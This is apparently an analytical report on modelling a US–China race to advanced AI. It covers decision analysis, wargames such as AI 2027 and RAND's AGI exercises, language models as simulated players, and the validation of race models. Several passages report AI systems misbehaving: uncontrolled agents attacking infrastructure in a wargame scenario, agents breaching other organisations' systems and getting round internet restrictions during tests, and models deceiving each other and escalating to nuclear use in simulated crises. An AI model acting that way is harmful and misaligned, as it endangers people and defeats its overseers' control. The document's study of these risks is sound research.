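RAND's *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) dealt with intelligent attackers without modelling their response to the policy. It reported interim results comparing three options for Congress: keeping the federal guarantee, letting it expire, or keeping it and requiring insurers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

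The analysts varied the likelihood of a large attack, and so in effect sampled the rival's behaviour. That seems reasonable for this question, since terrorists are unlikely to pick a building based on its owner's insurance policy. It would be a poor choice for a study of where to place guards, because attackers could move to an unguarded target.

The guarantee helped with conventional attacks but did little to address the risk from unconventional weapons. Requiring insurers to cover attacks with those weapons, with no other change, had little benefit and could cause serious problems in the market for conventional cover. The response that mattered here was probably that of the insurers, who could raise prices or withdraw if the law made them take on a risk they could not limit.

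The final study revised the proposal, finding that required cover could work better if the government stepped in after a smaller loss and gave firmer assurance that insurers would not pay for losses above the programme's $100 billion cap (Insurance Journal, *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2007). Lempert called this a robust strategy because it addressed insurers' uncertainty about their exposure. However, LaTourrette and Clancy (2014), in *The Impact on Federal Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, found that the programme saves taxpayers money only on smaller losses, and that the government would spend less without it if losses exceeded about $50 billion.

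Models of some defence problems need to include an attacker who reacts. Banks and colleagues describe an application of adversarial risk analysis to piracy, in which a shipowner chooses protection, pirates see it and decide whether to attack, and the owner then responds.

### Does worst-case planning invite escalation?

A country that prepares for the worst may provoke it. Abraham and colleagues describe the security dilemma, in which one country's safety measures threaten others, especially when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. In the two-country game at c = 3, two worst-case planners race and get 3 each, although both could have had 6. Each then takes the other's racing as proof that it was right to be cautious.

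The usual reply is that a government cannot rely on a rival's goodwill for its security. This is a strong argument against unconditional restraint, which is worth only 0.6 if the rival races, but a weaker one against restraint that ends when the government sees the rival racing.

The next table compares the options in the repeated game at c = 3. It uses the earlier interim returns and the same chance of reaching AGI in each round, with a return of 0.6 for holding back alone.

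| American policy | Rival always races | Rival holds back until the United States races |
|---|---|---|
| Race from the start | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Hold back until the rival races | 9.8 | 15 |

A strict worst-case planner still races, because 10.2 is more than 9.8, and so gives up a possible gain of 4.2 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. RDM does not require that choice. Conditional restraint is the better option here under minimax regret, and also under a satisficing minimum of 9 if officials count how often they would do much better than the minimum.

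Racing also has the lowest maximum regret in the one-round game at c = 3, so switching to minimax regret is not enough by itself. Conditional restraint does better because the United States can respond before much harm is done. If the United States took five rounds to notice that the rival was racing, its payoff against that rival would fall from 9.8 to 8.5. If it never noticed, the payoff would fall to 6, and conditional restraint would have the same maximum regret as racing from the start.

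## Using wargames together with models

In a wargame, people play the leaders in a simulated conflict, and a referee or a set of rules determines the outcome of their moves. A tabletop exercise is a lighter version in which a facilitator takes a group through a crisis and asks what they would do. Analysts who model a rival have to guess how it makes decisions, whereas in a game they can watch other people make those decisions.

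### What games can and cannot supply

A race model contains only the moves its author put in, but wargame players can think of others. In one RAND exercise on the race with China, players suggested giving American AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data, which is not among the seven candidate policies described earlier. Players can also misread the situation, whereas both governments in the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues know all the payoffs and odds. Most race models treat a government as a single player, but when wargame players represent different departments, they have to argue their way to a decision before the "United States" can act.

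Games are a poor way to estimate how often something happens, because each one takes many people hours and researchers can run only a few. If none of four similar games ended in war, the true share of such games ending in war could still be as high as 53 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 43 games without a war, the upper limit would be 7 per cent.

Controlled comparisons need even more games. Suppose inspections cut the share of games that end in a race from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. An analyst would need about 90 games with inspections and 90 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this drop. A model can run both sets in less than a second.

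### Three AI race games and their records

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, but these frequently came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

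These patterns give modellers useful ideas for what to add, since only one of the six main race models lets a competitor hide its progress and none includes theft. They are weaker evidence of how often agreements fail, because the record depends heavily on what facilitators noticed and remembered, and some facilitators had helped design the game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. A game can show how such competition might develop, but it cannot validate the alarm, because the designers chose the rules that reward and punish racing.

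RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and need no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually take the roles of senior officials who advise the American president on a crisis 12 to 18 months away. The crisis changes in a second turn, usually for the worse. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, though the published reports cover far fewer.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. In the first turn, before they knew this, players who thought China might be responsible wanted an assertive response that would also pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was to blame,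 they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

A model in which each government always knows who did what cannot produce this dilemma. An analyst could add it by giving each government a signal about who launched an attack, with some chance that the signal is wrong.

The four runs cannot show whether experienced officials respond differently from analysts. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 played in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between the groups' responses may not be due to experience.

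*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report, covers six runs of Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players' advice depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or slow China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

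In both scenarios the players advise the American side, and the scenario's designers decide what China does. The records therefore contain a good deal of evidence about how Americans might argue over a Chinese programme, but none about how Beijing would respond to their decision. More runs of the same design would not fill this gap. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, reports ten exercises on an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These exercises widen the range of players and crises, but they are not about the AI race.

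The third game comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. According to its *About Us* page, the group had run the exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players and each session lasting four hours. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

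The starting point makes some of these results unsurprising. By April 2027 in the scenario, AI is already speeding up AI research on both sides, so a game that ends with superintelligence is little evidence of whether the world will get to that starting point. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also mentions about 25 exercises as a source for the scenario (more than a dozen, according to the project's other page), so later games that start from the scenario and end in similar ways are not independent confirmation of it.

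Changing one role can be more informative. In one variant of the exercise, a cautious and capable American government led the effort to pause AI, and the human players won easily. In another, China took that role, and the AIs won. A participant in both thought that China had less leverage because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. One game of each kind proves very little, but modellers can test this explanation. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries are identical, so the result would be the same whichever of them proposed the pause.

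### Four ways to combine games and models

| Combination | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Use games to extend the models | Players' moves, misunderstandings and arguments | New policy levers, uncertainties and race structures |
| Use models to referee games | Players' moves and one set of parameter values | The result of each turn, or the odds for a dice roll |
| Use scenario discovery to choose games | The conditions in which a policy fails | A starting situation and a briefing for each team |
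| Use game records to describe rivals | What each team knew and how it responded | Alternative decision rules for the rival, a(x, l) |

In the first combination, analysts mark every move in the wargame's record that the models cannot represent, then decide which of these moves could change a policy's ranking. To represent players' access to classified data, they might only need to set a higher speed for American companies, but to represent mistaken attribution they need a new model structure.

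A model can help a referee who would otherwise have to improvise. Suppose the American team pauses with a lead of 0.2 and the Chinese team races. With the parameter values used earlier, the Leuven model by Roussel and colleagues gives the Chinese team a 38 per cent chance of winning, and the referee can roll dice to decide the winner at those odds. Another group can play the same game with different parameter values. Players may learn to exploit the model instead of competing with each other, so the referee should be free to overrule it when a team does something the model does not cover.

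Scenario discovery helps analysts decide which few games to run. A game that starts well inside a region where the policy nearly always fails is useful for finding ways to fix the policy. One that starts near the region's edge may show which human decisions determine whether the policy fails.

The fourth combination has a long history at RAND. In the 1980s, Paul Davis and colleagues developed the RAND Strategy Assessment System, which combined wargaming with computer simulation. Programs or people could play the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries, and a combat model calculated the results. The analysts wrote alternative versions of the American program, "Sam", and the Soviet program, "Ivan", because they did not know how the real leaders would reason. Davis later helped develop exploratory analysis. His 2022 paper with Paul Bracken, *Artificial intelligence for wargaming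 and modeling*, discusses how to design games and models as a family.

Game records are better used to write several models of the opponent (several "Ivans") than one average model. If half the Chinese teams match an American acceleration and half ignore it, an average rule would have Beijing accelerate half as much as Washington, which no team did.

### One US–China case through a full cycle

The example below starts from Two Moonshots, but all its numbers are invented. American officials hear that China has started a crash programme. They can support the leading American company at once, or first check whether the report is true and support the company only if it is.

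The payoffs come from the two-country game with prizes of 10 and 2 and a harm from haste of 3. Checking always gives the right answer, but if China is already racing, the delay reduces the United States' payoff by d.

| American policy | China is holding back | China is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Support now, and Beijing does not react | 5.4 | 3 |
| Support now, and Beijing starts racing in response | 3 | 3 |
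| Check first | 6 | 3 − d |

The loss from delay, d, can't exceed 2.4, because a country that never responds to a racing rival still gets 0.6. If the report is as likely to be true as false and Beijing would not react to American support, checking first is better only when d is below 0.6. If Beijing would react, checking first is better for every possible value of d.

The analysts then run 10,000 futures. They vary the chance that the report is true from 0 to 100 per cent and d from 0 to 2.4, and let Beijing react in half of them. Checking first does worse than immediate support in 60 per cent of the futures where Beijing would not react, and in 27 per cent of those where it would. Using scenario discovery, the analysts find a box in which the report is more likely true than false and Beijing would not react. Checking first does worse in 90 per cent of the futures in the box (its density),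 and the box contains 52 per cent of all the futures where checking first does worse (its coverage).

Officials can ask intelligence agencies about the first condition. The second concerns what people in Beijing would do, so it is worth testing in a wargame. The analysts set the chance that the report is true at one half and d at 1.5, values at which the better policy depends entirely on Beijing's reaction. This time they add a Chinese team of people who know Chinese politics. They tell that team in private that it has no crash programme, give the American team the false report, and have the Americans announce support for the company.

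Suppose that in three of four sessions the Chinese team starts a crash programme in response, and in the fourth it offers inspections to show that the report is false. The analysts should keep both original rules and add a third, in which Beijing offers inspections. The third rule also needs a new move in the model, because an accepted inspection could replace the American check and shorten the delay. The analysts should not set the chance of a crash programme at 75 per cent, since three out of four is compatible with any true rate from about 19 to 99 per cent.

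The games and the model can also help to improve the policy. Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to judge quickly what AGI would mean and to have a framework for working with AI companies. If these preparations keep the cost of delay below 0.6, then under the two original rules, checking first fails in 31 per cent of futures where Beijing would not react, down from 60, and in 9 per cent where it would, down from 27.

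The next game should test whether the American team would wait for the check. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal processes. If teams keep abandoning the check under pressure, the model has been scoring a policy the government could not carry out.

### Language models as players

A language model can play a crisis hundreds of times overnight, which seems to solve the problem of repetition. It could also play China in exercises that have no Chinese team. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI adversary in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Wolfe notes that interest in military uses of AI has focused mostly on systems that help people make decisions, and much less on systems that play the opponent.

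The best-known comparison of language models with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for which Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional US–China crisis in teams, then had language models simulate the teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive and differed significantly on individual actions. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it simulated a discussion before deciding. The simulated discussions were poor and unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

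If the simulated hawk and dove soon agree, that is a serious problem for anyone studying bargaining inside a government, because the simulation leaves out the part of the game that a formal race model most needs.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about each other's beliefs. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

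No leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945, so the models' behaviour looks unlike that of real leaders. This comparison needs some caution because Payne put the models in severe crises, which real leaders have worked hard to avoid. Payne sees such simulations as a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *GT-HARMBENCH* how much the choice of model matters. They gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios, each ending after a single decision. In one, a defence minister chooses whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up deployment. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for both sides together 98 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. The researchers later ran part of the set five more times on 13 of the models,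 leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, which their providers had withdrawn. For each of the 13, the prisoner's dilemma results had a standard deviation of at most 8 percentage points.

Repetition therefore gives a precise estimate of how one model behaves, but models differ from each other by much more than the error that repetition removes. At least one of those two models is wrong by 48 percentage points or more, whatever share of real leaders would choose restraint in such dilemmas.

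Suppose real leaders would race half the time and human players behave just as they would. Ten human games would estimate how often leaders race with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and 43 games would reduce the error to about 8. A language model that played a million games would be more accurate than the ten human games only if its own rate of racing were within about 16 points of the true rate, and more accurate than the 43 games only if it were within about 8. Nobody can check that for an AI race, and human players are also imperfect stand-ins for leaders.

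Analysts may mostly want to know the effect of a change, such as adding inspections. If a language model is too aggressive both with and without inspections, its bias may or may not cancel out when they compare the two. Mutual restraint should be easier to reach in a stag hunt, another name for a coordination game of the kind used here, than in a prisoner's dilemma. On average, Cobben and colleagues' models did choose the better action more often in stag hunts, 57 per cent of the time compared with 47. But five of the 15 models chose it less often in stag hunts, including GPT-5.2, which chose it 31 per cent of the time compared with 59 in prisoner's dilemmas. The scenarios also differed between the two games, so this is a rough test, but it gives little reason to trust even the direction of an effect found with one model.

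Running a game many times with a language model is more useful for finding possible moves than for estimating how often players would choose them. If a model makes an unexpected move in one game out of 200, the move has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in ten games and a more than 99 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000. People who know the rival can then judge whether the move is plausible. Analysts can also use several language models to suggest different rules for how the rival might behave, provided they do not treat the share of models that follow a rule as the probability that the rival will follow it. Newer models may behave quite differently from the ones in these studies, so analysts need to repeat the comparison with human players whenever the model changes.

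### Three objections to wargames

Critics say that wargames present their designers' assumptions as findings. In Robot Insurgency, every group faced a rogue AI because RAND had written one into the second turn. The players' wish for better ways to shut down infected systems is therefore advice for handling that crisis, but it isn't evidence of how likely the crisis is. Formal models have the same fault, but anyone can change a parameter in a published formula and run it again. Game designers can make their own assumptions easier to test by publishing their rules and the referee's decisions, and by running versions that start from opposite assumptions. They should also list the outcomes that the rules made impossible.

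The players are rarely the people who would decide in a real crisis. They know nobody will die, they have two or four hours, and most have never had to answer to a president or a party leadership. Smith and colleagues reply in part that they wanted a wide range of experience because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. A varied group is reasonable for collecting ideas and possible reactions, but that does not justify using its choices to predict the National Security Council's. Those choices are even less useful for predicting what China's leadership would do, because foreign experts are usually the only available substitutes.

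The gap is widest when a person plays an advanced AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking that role in the AI 2027 exercise. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and his character became steadily more capable. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Games may therefore understate what such a system could do, though they could also overstate it if the designer gave the AI player very generous powers.

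Adler's title also illustrates the third objection, that a vivid game can persuade people more than it should. An official who has played a game about losing control of an AI may remember it better than a table of 10,000 futures, although the game covered only one of them. Defenders reply that making the scenario memorable is partly the purpose. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and people who have practised a decision may find its difficulties sooner.

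Organisers can separate the two effects by asking players for estimates before and after the game. Players who become less confident that their department could identify an attacker within a week may have learned something from the game, because they have just tried to do it. But if they come to think that a rogue AI attack is more likely, they are probably responding to a crisis that the game's designers invented.

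## Testing race models when no such race has been run before

Nobody can check wargames or formal models against a past race to advanced AI, because there has not been one. A water agency, by contrast, can run its model on past rainfall and compare the results with past shortages. There will probably be only one AI race to learn from, and its outcome may not show whether a model's estimate was right. For example, a 70 per cent chance of mutual racing could be a correct estimate even if both sides hold back.

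The players can also read the model. If a respected study predicts that both sides will hold back, each has more reason to expect restraint from the other, which may help make the prediction true. A convincing forecast of disaster may lead governments to prevent it, and the forecast then looks wrong.

### What agreement with the facts can prove

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where every part is known. A groundwater model needs estimates of things that nobody has measured everywhere, such as how easily water moves through the rock. If the model's output disagrees with observations, the theory or one of these estimates may be wrong. Agreement doesn't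 prove the model true either, because two errors may have cancelled out or a different model might have produced the same output.

Race models have the same problem. An observer who sees two countries racing can't tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game in which neither trusts the other.

Modellers often adjust a model to fit half the data and then check it against the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the check usually fails and leads to more adjustment, so it is part of the fitting. They do think that the more numerous and varied a model's successful predictions are, the more likely its basic idea is to be sound, but this support is always partial.

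In *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND gave four conditions for validating a model's predictions. Analysts must be able to observe and measure the situation, its structure must stay the same over time, that structure must also hold when conditions outside the model change, and there must be plenty of data. An AI race fails all four because developers hide their progress, new competitors and governments can enter, an election can change a country's aims, and there is only one race to draw data from.

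### Uses for a model that nobody can validate

Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential, some called it impossible, and some said it could only show that a model is wrong. Much of this dispute disappears once people specify what the model is for. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) treats a model as a tool for a task, and evaluating it as much more than comparing its results with observations.

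In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) calls a model bad if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is conjecture that no data support or contradict. Every race model is bad in this sense. Three of the six legitimate uses Hodges lists for bad models are organising data, illustrating an idea in order to sell it, and training people. The other three matter more for AI policy.

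One approach is to argue from a favourable case. JANUS, a combat simulation, assumed that new weapons worked as advertised. The army could reject a weapon that did badly even in JANUS, because real combat would be harder, but it learned little when a weapon did well. Similarly, if a treaty failed in a race model even when both governments knew all the payoffs, that result could count against the treaty.

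Hodges adds that the analyst must show that reality differs from the model in the direction the argument needs. The treaty example may fail this check, because in the robust games described earlier, countries unsure how harmful haste would be could sustain restraint that fully informed countries could not.

Analysts can also use a model as a source of ideas, which they then have to verify by other means. Hodges compares combat models with a cheaper source, his 15-year-old nephew. The nephew could fill in blank briefing charts with numbers, and the researchers would discard any chart they could not explain. Hodges thinks modellers already treat their output in much the same way.

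A system can also work despite using a bad model. The US Air Force tested a repair scheduler called DRIVE, which assumed that aircraft parts fail more predictably than they do. Early results suggested that it scheduled repairs well anyway. The air force could learn this from results at the repair depot, without relying on the model.

### Past races

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, produced the best-known equations for arms races between the two world wars. If x and y are the two sides' military spending, then

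dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = kx − ay + h.

Here k is the reaction to the other side's spending, a is the restraining effect of a side's own costs, and g and h are standing grievances. In this simple version, both sides have the same k and a, and spending grows without limit if k is greater than a.

Richardson tested the equations on France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The four countries' combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases were about £6 million, £10 million, £24 million and £50 million. When plotted against total spending, they fall almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of about 0.73.

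The close fit is consistent with an arms race, but also with no arms race at all. Adding the two equations together shows that the slope equals k − a, so the data cannot separate k from a. A k of 0.9 and an a of 0.17 give this slope, but so do a k of zero and an a of −0.73, which describe two alliances that ignore each other while their own budgets grow faster and faster. Later attempts to fit such equations to American and Soviet spending generally found weak or unstable reactions, although the equations have fitted India and Pakistan better.

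Past races differed in ways that matter for the choice of models. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb before the war ended, yet the American project continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A model in which effort depends only on the rival's progress would have predicted a slowdown. In the naval race before 1914, Germany fell back from about 1912 without any treaty, because it needed the money for its army. During the space race, President Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in 1963. The Soviet Union lost prestige by coming second, but little military power.

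These cases help modellers decide which race structures to include, such as a laggard that runs out of money or a prize that turns out to be small. They are poor evidence of how often rivals race, because people remember the races that happened. Sweden, for example, worked on nuclear weapons but abandoned the effort in the 1960s, and it seldom appears in lists of arms races.

### People in the laboratory

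*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested a race model on people. Its researchers, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a technology company against one other participant. In every round, safe development moved a company one step forward and unsafe development moved it one and a half steps. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

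Winners who had played unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the race. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

The table shows how often people played unsafe alongside the evolutionary model's predictions for its main setting, in which players reliably copy successful strategies.

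| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, model | Unsafe choices, people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts a collapse in unsafe play between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, but participants showed no change in this comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results, and participants in it played unsafe somewhat more often. The model fits the data better if players copy success much less reliably and experiment more, but this is the kind of adjustment that Oreskes and colleagues warn about. Participants also chose among six gambles before the race, and these choices did not predict who would play unsafe.

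The rival's last move seemed to matter more. If a player who has just played safe in a roughly level race would play unsafe half the time after a safe move by the rival, the main analysis estimates that an unsafe move by the rival raises that to about 65 per cent. In the preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, it rises only to about 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). The effect is plausible, since people reciprocate in many repeated games, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

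The evidence for the effect in the title is even weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play mainly when both players had just played safe, and this result was significant only in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, being behind was associated with less unsafe play. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much unsafe play competition causes.

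The participants were individuals playing for £2, and a company with lawyers and analysts might respond more to a 90 per cent risk. The loss also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas most of the race models concern a disaster that harms both sides.

### Matching the average for the wrong reasons

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), by Fernández Domingos, Han and others, compares people with seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

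GPT-5.4-nano plays differently from people, although its average of 54 per cent makes it look like a good substitute for them. When the researchers used an algorithm to sort all the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, people appeared in every pattern, but 52 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but one of the worst for GPT-5.4-nano. An analyst who checked only the average would have been badly misled about how the players respond to one another.

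The average rate of unsafe play is also easy to change. Telling a language model in the prompt that it was a bold risk-taker instead of a cautious one raised the rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An analyst could therefore match almost any human rate by rewording the prompt.

A language model may not understand the game. When questioned, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

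### Does haste buy a lead?

Before a race finishes, analysts can test the assumption that neglecting safety saves time, because companies know how many weeks safety work has added to their past projects.

The value of haste depends on how much the time saved raises the chance of winning. Suppose two programmes are equally good, and each one's finishing date varies randomly around its expected date, with a standard deviation of six months. The next table shows what haste would then be worth in the two-country game with prizes of 10 and 2.

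| Time that haste saves | Hasty country's chance of winning | Harm above which mutual restraint can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 52% | 0.2 |
| Three months | 64% | 1.1 |
| Seven months | 80% | 2.4 |

The 80 per cent used in earlier examples therefore corresponds to haste saving about seven months. If company records showed a saving of three months, a harm of 1.5 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

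The records would also have to include time lost to failures. If haste saves three months but brings a one-in-three chance of a nine-month stoppage, it saves nothing on average. No published study appears to have compared the time AI companies save through haste with the time they lose to the failures it causes, and doing so would be one of the easier ways to improve the models.

Testing the parts of a model separately does not validate the whole, because the effect of one part may depend on the others. For example, rushing might save three months in an ordinary project, but much less when a government is watching or much more when AI systems do most of the research.

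### Predictions and the pauses of 2026

Modellers can also write down a prediction and later compare it with what happens. *Prediction*, a review of three policy models, found that predicting without knowing the outcome can expose weaknesses that a good fit to past data hides. Three cases are a small sample, but the finding supports the complaint about models adjusted until they fit past data.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. It judged that AI had progressed at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace on the measures it could quantify, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The forecasters graded their own work, but anyone can check the grades against the published scenario. The grades mainly concern the speed of AI progress, which is an input to a race model. They are weak evidence about how rivals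 behave, especially since the scenario has two endings, one in which the leading company races on and one in which it slows down.

Events from July to September 2026 give more direct evidence about behaviour. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose systems had breached three organisations during tests, reported on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for October.

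Rivals voiced support more often than they matched the pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September. Both models must have been in development well before OpenAI's latest pause, so the launches don't show that either company sped up because of it.

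The race models differ on whether a leader should pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that has gone far enough beyond what is safe pauses until safety work or its rival catches up, while the follower races. The Leuven model by Roussel and colleagues also has a case where the leader pauses and the follower races. Abraham and colleagues consider it unlikely that only one competitor would race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues nobody can stop.

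The pauses therefore seem to support the first two models, but only slightly. Fudenberg and Koh's paper is dated 24 September and cites Amodei's essay, so the August pauses were not a blind test of the paper. Outsiders also can't be sure that OpenAI was the leader, because companies keep their newest systems private. A company whose software has just broken into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop even if it has no rivals. A two-week pause also gives up little, and in the table above it hardly changes the chance of winning.

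Even a clean test would settle little by itself. Suppose one model gave a 70 per cent chance that a leader would pause after such an incident, and another gave 40 per cent. After one pause, someone who began with equal confidence in both models would be 64 per cent confident that the first was better. It would take six pauses in a row to reach 95 per cent, and repeated pauses by one company after similar incidents would not count as separate tests.

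How OpenAI ends its latest pause will be more informative. The company has said it will resume once it is confident it has additional safeguards. Resuming without better safeguards while clearly ahead would be evidence against Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Other modellers could publish their own predictions before OpenAI resumes.

### A graded standard

A model needs more testing the more a decision relies on it. The table gives a proposed standard for each of three uses, and each standard adds to the requirements above it.

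| Use | What the model must pass |
|---|---|
| Illustrate a mechanism | Other people can reproduce the result, and the modeller names the assumption that produces it |
| Rank policies | People respond in the predicted direction to whatever the policy changes; the ranking holds over the full range of every untested parameter; other models that fit the same evidence agree |
| Set a trigger | Officials can measure the indicator in time to act; the trigger has worked on events that nobody used to choose it, with false alarms and misses both counted |

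All six main race models can illustrate a mechanism, because this only requires showing that something can happen. For example, the two-country game shows that a safety advance can start a race. The claim that safety advances usually do so needs evidence from outside the model.

A model must meet the requirement for ranking policies separately for each policy. The evolutionary model in its main setting wrongly predicted how people would respond when their private risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent. Analysts should therefore not use that version to rank heavy fines, which work by raising private risk, unless they have evidence that companies respond differently. In the 2026 experiment, every participant could see their rival's moves. To rank inspections, researchers could run the laboratory race with those moves visible in some games and hidden in others.

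If models that fit the evidence equally well rank the policies differently, analysts should report each ranking. They can still reject a policy that fails under modelled conditions more favourable than the real ones, as long as they check, as Hodges recommends, that the modelled conditions are in fact more favourable.

A trigger needs the strictest test because a government may act on it quickly and without further debate. As with DRIVE, officials should judge it by how well it works in rehearsals and smaller incidents, never by running it inside the model that suggested it. Even a trigger that missed none of ten incidents could still have a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent. No race model has come close to this standard. Fudenberg and Koh's example has a threshold at a hazard of 2 per cent a year, but officials could not use it as a trigger because nobody can measure that hazard while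 the firms are racing.

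## Whether many models are less arbitrary than one

Critics argue that running many race models doesn't make up for being unable to validate any single one, because somebody still has to choose the models, the range for each parameter, how values are spread within that range, and the line between success and failure. One run of the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues needs four numbers: the two prizes, the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and the harm from haste. An ensemble needs a lower limit, an upper limit and a sampling pattern for each, which makes twelve choices, and the evidence for these is no better than the evidence for the original four numbers. On this view, the analyst has only moved the arbitrary choices to where fewer people look for them, and readers will mistake the resulting percentage for a measurement.

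### One game, four answers

The two-country game shows how much these choices can matter. It is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

with x for the careful country's chance, A − B for the prize gap and c for the harm. Suppose the analyst keeps the earlier even sampling of x (0 to 0.5) and A − B (0 to 1), and changes only the sampling of c.

The left-hand side, the gain from racing alone, averages 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If c is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.2 exceeds 20 per cent of the values of c, and a gain of 0.3 exceeds 30 per cent. The share of dilemmas therefore equals the average gain, 12.5 per cent.

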